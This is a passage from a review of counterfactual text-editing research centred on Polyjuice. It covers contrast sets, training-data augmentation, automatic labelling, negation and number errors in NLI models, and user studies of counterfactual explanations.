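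Generators have kept improving at changing predictions. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) built iFlip, described in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, which lets a language model revise a failed edit up to five times and stops once the prediction changes. They did not test Polyjuice. Depending on the model and the kind of feedback, iFlip changed the prediction for 96–100% of film reviews and 73–98% of news stories, but for only 44–66% of NLI pairs when it edited the first sentence.

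Much of iFlip's advantage comes from checking and retrying. With the smallest model, OLMo2-7B, retrying without feedback reached 96% on film reviews, compared with 59% for a single FIZLE attempt. A Polyjuice user can similarly generate many edits and keep those that change the prediction.

An earlier study, *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022), tested whether Polyjuice could remove every mention of a religious or sexual minority from a comment while keeping the correct label and most of the meaning. The researchers needed such edits to check whether a toxicity classifier treats harmless comments as toxic because they mention the group. They used Polyjuice to generate 16 edits for each of 200 comments about Islam, half of them from versions with the relevant words blanked out, and a program picked the best.

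Only 10.5% of the edits Polyjuice picked were good, compared with 62.3% for LaMDA, a large language model from Google, and 84.5% for simple word substitution. The high rate for substitution was partly due to the topic. On three other topics it was 35–50%, about the same as LaMDA's. Three of the authors rated the edits without seeing which method had produced each one.

Of Polyjuice's edits, 71% were fluent and 89% kept the correct label, but only 15% removed the reference to Islam. One changed "Muslim" to "islandic" and left "islam" and "islamic" in place. Since this test did not reward changed predictions, it is better evidence of a real weakness in Polyjuice, which lets users choose the form and position of an edit but gives them little control over its subject. LaMDA could follow an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims", but none of Polyjuice's eight control codes can express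 that.

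## What Polyjuice's edits showed about models and their users

Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice's edits to test models, to train them, to look for patterns in their mistakes and to explain individual predictions. Testing and training require the correct label for each edit. Polyjuice doesn't supply labels, so the team paid crowd workers to add them.

### Contrast sets without experts

In each round, a worker saw a labelled example and three edits of it, and either labelled each edit or rejected it as not fluent. A session of 22 rounds took about 15 minutes and paid $2.50. Two rounds had known answers, which helped Wu and colleagues exclude careless workers. Two people labelled each edit, and the team kept an edit only if both agreed. One of the researchers labelled 100 sentiment edits and matched the workers on 88%.

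To make contrast sets, the team dropped the 40–63% of edits, depending on the task, that kept the original's correct label. They then tested publicly available classifiers and reported the best one for each task.

| Test set | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits | Drop (points) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8% | 84.9% | 8.9 | 76.1% |
| NLI | 91.6% | 72.3% | 19.3 | 56.4% |
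| QQP | 87.5% | 75.3% | 12.2 | 61.1% |
| Expert-made sets (average for classifiers) | – | – | 9.8 | about 64.1% |

The last row covers the sets that Gardner and colleagues' experts wrote by hand. Their tasks were mostly different, so the averages don't show which kind of set is harder. The fairest comparison is with the experts' film reviews. BERT's results on those were very close to the sentiment row, although the models and text lengths differ. People who only labelled edits therefore seem to have produced a test about as hard as one that researchers wrote themselves.

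The reported consistency of 56.4% is lower than would be possible if each original had a single edit. A model that got 91.6% of the originals and 72.3% of the edits right would then have to get both right in at least 91.6 + 72.3 − 100 = 63.9% of pairs. Wu and colleagues probably counted an original as a success only if the model was right on all of its edits. If so, a task with more edits per original gets a lower score for that reason alone.

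They estimated that Polyjuice reduced human effort by around 70%. On NLI, their workers needed about 36 seconds for each edit that passed the quality checks, while Kaushik's workers took about two minutes to write one (1 − 36/120 = 0.70). The two minutes leave out quality checks, so the real saving for training data is probably larger. The saving is smaller for contrast sets, because many of the labelled edits keep their original label and can't be used. If 40–63% of the NLI edits keep their label, each usable one takes 60 to 97 seconds, and the saving is only 19–50%.

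### Adding the edits to training data

For counterfactual augmentation, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 4,000 originals and 2,000 edits for sentiment, and on 20,000 originals and fewer than 2,000 edits for each of the other two tasks. The comparison models used the same total number of examples, all originals. The table gives accuracy on some of the test sets.

| Task | Test data | Originals only | With Polyjuice edits |
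|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Same source as the training data | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| | Tweets (Senti140) | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| | Kaushik's film reviews | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| NLI | Same source (SNLI) | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| | DNC, a challenge set | 54.5% | 57.7% |
| | Stress tests | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| QQP | Same source | 84.5% | 84.7% |
| | PAWS, pairs that share most of their words | 37.0% | 38.7% |

The edits made almost no difference on data like the training data but helped on some of the other datasets. The largest gain for sentiment, 3.2 points, is also the least trustworthy, because Polyjuice was trained on revised reviews from the same collection. On PAWS the model improved but was still right less than half the time. On NLI, Wu and colleagues could also compare their edits with the same number of Kaushik's human-written ones. The human-written edits brought accuracy on DNC to 55.8%, and Polyjuice's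 cheaper edits did at least as well.

For NLI and QQP, a pilot study found that training on random Polyjuice edits helped no more than training on the same number of ordinary examples. The team then searched for words likely to matter, such as prepositions, and placed the blanks there, so that "His surfboard is beneath him" became "His surfboard is next to him". The gains on these two tasks were therefore partly due to the people who chose where to edit. Too many edits could also reduce accuracy, as happened on Amazon book reviews when edits made up a large share of the training data.

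Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why even human-written edits often help less than expected. Suppose a premise entails "The two children near the lady are eating something", and an annotator changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. Every other word now appears once under each label, so a model that learns from the pair relies on the verb alone. It may then miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three", which it might have caught after training on ordinary examples. Kaushik's revisions stopped models from using "romantic" as a clue in the same way, but here the model loses a clue it needs.

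To test this, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik's NLI edits by kind, using categories from Polyjuice, and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one kind. Training on insertions instead of 1,400 ordinary examples raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered it on negations from 69.3% to 55.0%. Using more kinds of edit in the same amount of data helped the model on a different NLI dataset. But even with every kind included, the edits beat ordinary examples only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

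The human-written edits also strengthened an existing bias in NLI data, where contradictions contain "no" or "not" more often than other examples do. On examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy dropped from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Joshi and He suggest generating varied edits with a language model and paying people to label them, as Wu and colleagues had done, but they did not test Polyjuice's edits. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them on sentiment classification in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*. Their model was wrong on 19.1% of Polyjuice's negations when its training data contained no edits, 11.2% when it contained every kind of edit except negation, and 2.2% when it contained every kind. The other seven kinds showed the same pattern. Training on varied edits therefore partly protected the model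 against a kind it had never seen, though the test was easy because the same generator produced the training and test edits.

### Labelling edits automatically

Balashankar and colleagues also tried to reduce the need for human labels. They trained a second classifier on 100 human-labelled edits to predict an edit's label from the edit, the original sentence and the original's label. This classifier then labelled 900 more edits. A sentiment model trained on all 1,000 did about as well on new edits as one trained on human labels alone. Its error rate, averaged over the eight kinds of edit, fell from 19% to 2%. The 100 human-labelled edits by themselves had reduced it to 5%, so most of the benefit came from a small amount of human work.

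Language models that have not learned from such labels are less reliable. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had 90 people and 15 judge models label edits from five language models, then compared the share of labels that had changed according to each group. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. They nearly always overcounted changes in film-review sentences and undercounted them in NLI pairs. Judges that were good at the original task were not necessarily good at this one. BERT, for example, scored 95 out of 100 on ordinary news stories but was among the judges furthest from people on edited ones.

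The human labels in this study are doubtful. Annotators judged that the correct label had changed in every NLI edit, whichever model had written it, and the researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed their judgment. Agreement between annotators was only moderate.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on 500 ordinary news stories and edits that the judges had labelled. Accuracy on ordinary stories rose from 76.6% to between 77.4% and 88.1%, but the comparison model was trained on only the 500 originals, so the extra data may explain the gain. On edited stories with human labels, accuracy fell from 30.7% with every combination of generator and judge.

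All these experiments trained small classifiers. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), there has been little research on counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models, so it is unclear how much a current model would gain.

### Negations and numbers

Wu and colleagues also used Polyjuice to follow up one odd prediction across a whole dataset, much as an analyst would with Errudite. They started with the premise "A woman is holding a baby by a window" and the hypothesis "This woman is looking out the window", which RoBERTa correctly classified as neutral. The premise doesn't say whether she is looking out, so the negated hypothesis is also neutral. RoBERTa predicted neutral for "is not looking" but contradiction for "isn't looking" and "No woman is looking".

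They then generated negations for 895 examples that the model had correctly called neutral, and grouped the edits by pattern. "Not" and "n't" each moved the prediction to contradiction about 43% of the time, so the difference between them in the first example was not a general pattern. But replacing a determiner such as "a" or "the" with "no" moved the prediction to contradiction in 92.8% of 180 edits. The model seems to treat "no" as a sign of contradiction almost regardless of the premise.

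These percentages measure how often the model's prediction flipped. The error rates are unknown because Wu and colleagues did not collect correct labels for the edits. Some of the flips may be right. For example, given the invented premise "A dog runs past another dog", the statement "Both dogs are running" is neutral, because the second dog may be standing still, but "No dogs are running" is a contradiction. Such cases are probably uncommon, and most of the flips are likely to be errors, because a premise that doesn't settle whether a statement is true doesn't settle its exact negation either.

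When the model makes a mistake with numbers, it usually keeps a prediction that it should change. For example, "Two women are at a bar" follows from "Two women having drinks at the bar", but "Three women are at a bar" does not. Wu and colleagues took entailed sentences that contained a number and changed the number. They expected the prediction to flip every time, but it flipped in only 64.7% of cases, and in 30.2% when the premise did not state the number. The model appears to match number words without counting. Given a premise about "a boy and a girl", for instance, it accepted both "two kids" and "three kids".

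The model also handled phrases around numbers unevenly. Adding "exactly" or "only" to an entailed sentence changed the prediction to neutral 90% of the time, but adding "more than" changed it only 52.6% of the time, even though a premise about two women does not support "more than two women are at a bar".

So the flip rates of 92.8% for negations and 30.2% for numbers are both bad. The rate measures how strongly the model reacts to an edit, but a person still has to decide how the model should have reacted.

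### Edits that contradict an explanation

Feature attribution methods such as SHAP estimate a word's importance by hiding it, which may not match what happens when another word takes its place. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed showing users the SHAP scores together with a few edits that contradict them. To find these, they compare each word's score with the average effect of the edits that change it:

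D(t) = [s(t) + Σ w(e) × |p(x) − p(e)|] / (n + 1)

gap(t) = D(t) − s(t)

Here s(t) is the SHAP score of word t, and the sum runs over the n edits that change t. p(x) and p(e) are the model's probabilities for its original prediction before and after an edit. The weight w(e) is 1 divided by the number of words the edit changes, so each word in a two-word edit gets half the credit. Including s(t) in the average reduces the influence of a single extreme edit.

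In an invented example, "kids" has a score of 0.04 in the sentence "It is great for kids". Changing it to "adults" shifts the probability by 0.02, changing it to "no one" shifts it by 0.80, and an edit that also changes a second word shifts it by 0.60, which counts as 0.30. Then D = (0.04 + 0.02 + 0.80 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.29, and the gap, D minus the score, is 0.25, so the word matters much more than its score suggests. "Great" has a score of 0.50, but changing it to "scary" shifts the probability by only 0.02 and changing it to "dull" by only 0.05. Then D = 0.19 and the gap is −0.31, so the word matters less than its score suggests. The method picks the words with the largest positive and negative gaps and shows the most extreme edit of each, here "no one" and "scary".

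In one example from QQP, the model predicted with 98.2% confidence that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low score, yet changing it to "woman" flipped the prediction to non-duplicate. This is surprising but not clearly wrong, since advice about a friend may differ from advice about a woman one doesn't know. Changing "help a friend" to "find a friend" exposed a plain mistake, because the model still predicted a duplicate.

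### The study with 13 graduate students

To find out whether such edits tell users anything new, Wu and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students with experience in model explanation. In each round, a participant saw a QQP example with the model's prediction and SHAP scores, then wrote up to ten edits and saw the model's prediction for each. After that, the participant had to predict the model's output for six further edits, two from each of three sources:

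- random Polyjuice edits
- edits that two other graduate students had written to be surprising, given the SHAP scores
- Polyjuice edits that the formula had selected

Participants were wrong on 45% (± 6 points) of the selected edits, the highest error rate of the three and hardly better than guessing. The hand-written surprises also misled people often, but they took 1.5 to 2 hours to write for 20 examples. They were also less fluent: a rater judged 85% of them likely to come from a native speaker, compared with 95% of the selected Polyjuice edits.

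The participants' own edits help explain their mistakes. They wrote about six per round, 84% of which changed words with SHAP scores in the top 15%, and they rarely tried words with low scores. Trying a word did not always help either. One participant changed "help" to "play with", saw the prediction become non-duplicate, and wrongly expected "find" to have the same effect.

Experienced users did not foresee these cases, even after seeing an explanation and experimenting for themselves. This is partly due to the design, because the formula picks edits that contradict the scores participants had just read. The study also did not test whether seeing the selected edits helps people predict the model's output on new ones. This is the most important test of an explanation, and Weld and Bansal's standard of intelligibility would require the edits to pass it.

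### Can edits explain a model that had no part in writing them?

Polyjuice writes its edits without using the tested model, so *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* questions whether the tool's explanations reflect that model. In Wu and colleagues' view, the separation lets one pool of edits serve many purposes and makes the generator less likely to repeat what is already in a task's data, because it is not tied to that task.

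The objection is strongest when applied to the choice of edits. If a model's prediction flips when "woman" replaces "friend", the flip is a fact about the model, whoever wrote the edit. But Polyjuice may never generate the edits that a particular model is most sensitive to, and the user would have no way of noticing.

A newer approach is to have the tested model write the edits. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to change a text just enough to flip their own prediction. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. When prompted to identify the key words first, models made edits that overlapped more with words people had marked as important but flipped the prediction less often. An edit can therefore look more sensible to a person while revealing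 less about the model. The study did not test whether the edits help people.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the whole investigation. An AI agent picks an unexpected response from a model, proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error. The researchers then asked other agents to predict the effects of such edits without running them. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve these predictions.

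Those predictors were AI systems. There is less evidence about people, and it comes from studies of written explanations, in which a model gives reasons for its answer in ordinary language. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that such explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries after a change to the input, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

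In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants predicted correctly at first, then changed their minds because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

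Wu and colleagues had warned of a similar danger with Polyjuice. Users may accept its edits too quickly and stop thinking of their own. Polyjuice also makes some kinds of edits more often than others, in ways that are hard to predict. In some contexts, for example, it produces negative words slightly more often than positive ones. An analyst who looks only at its edits could mistake Polyjuice's biases for weaknesses in the model being tested.
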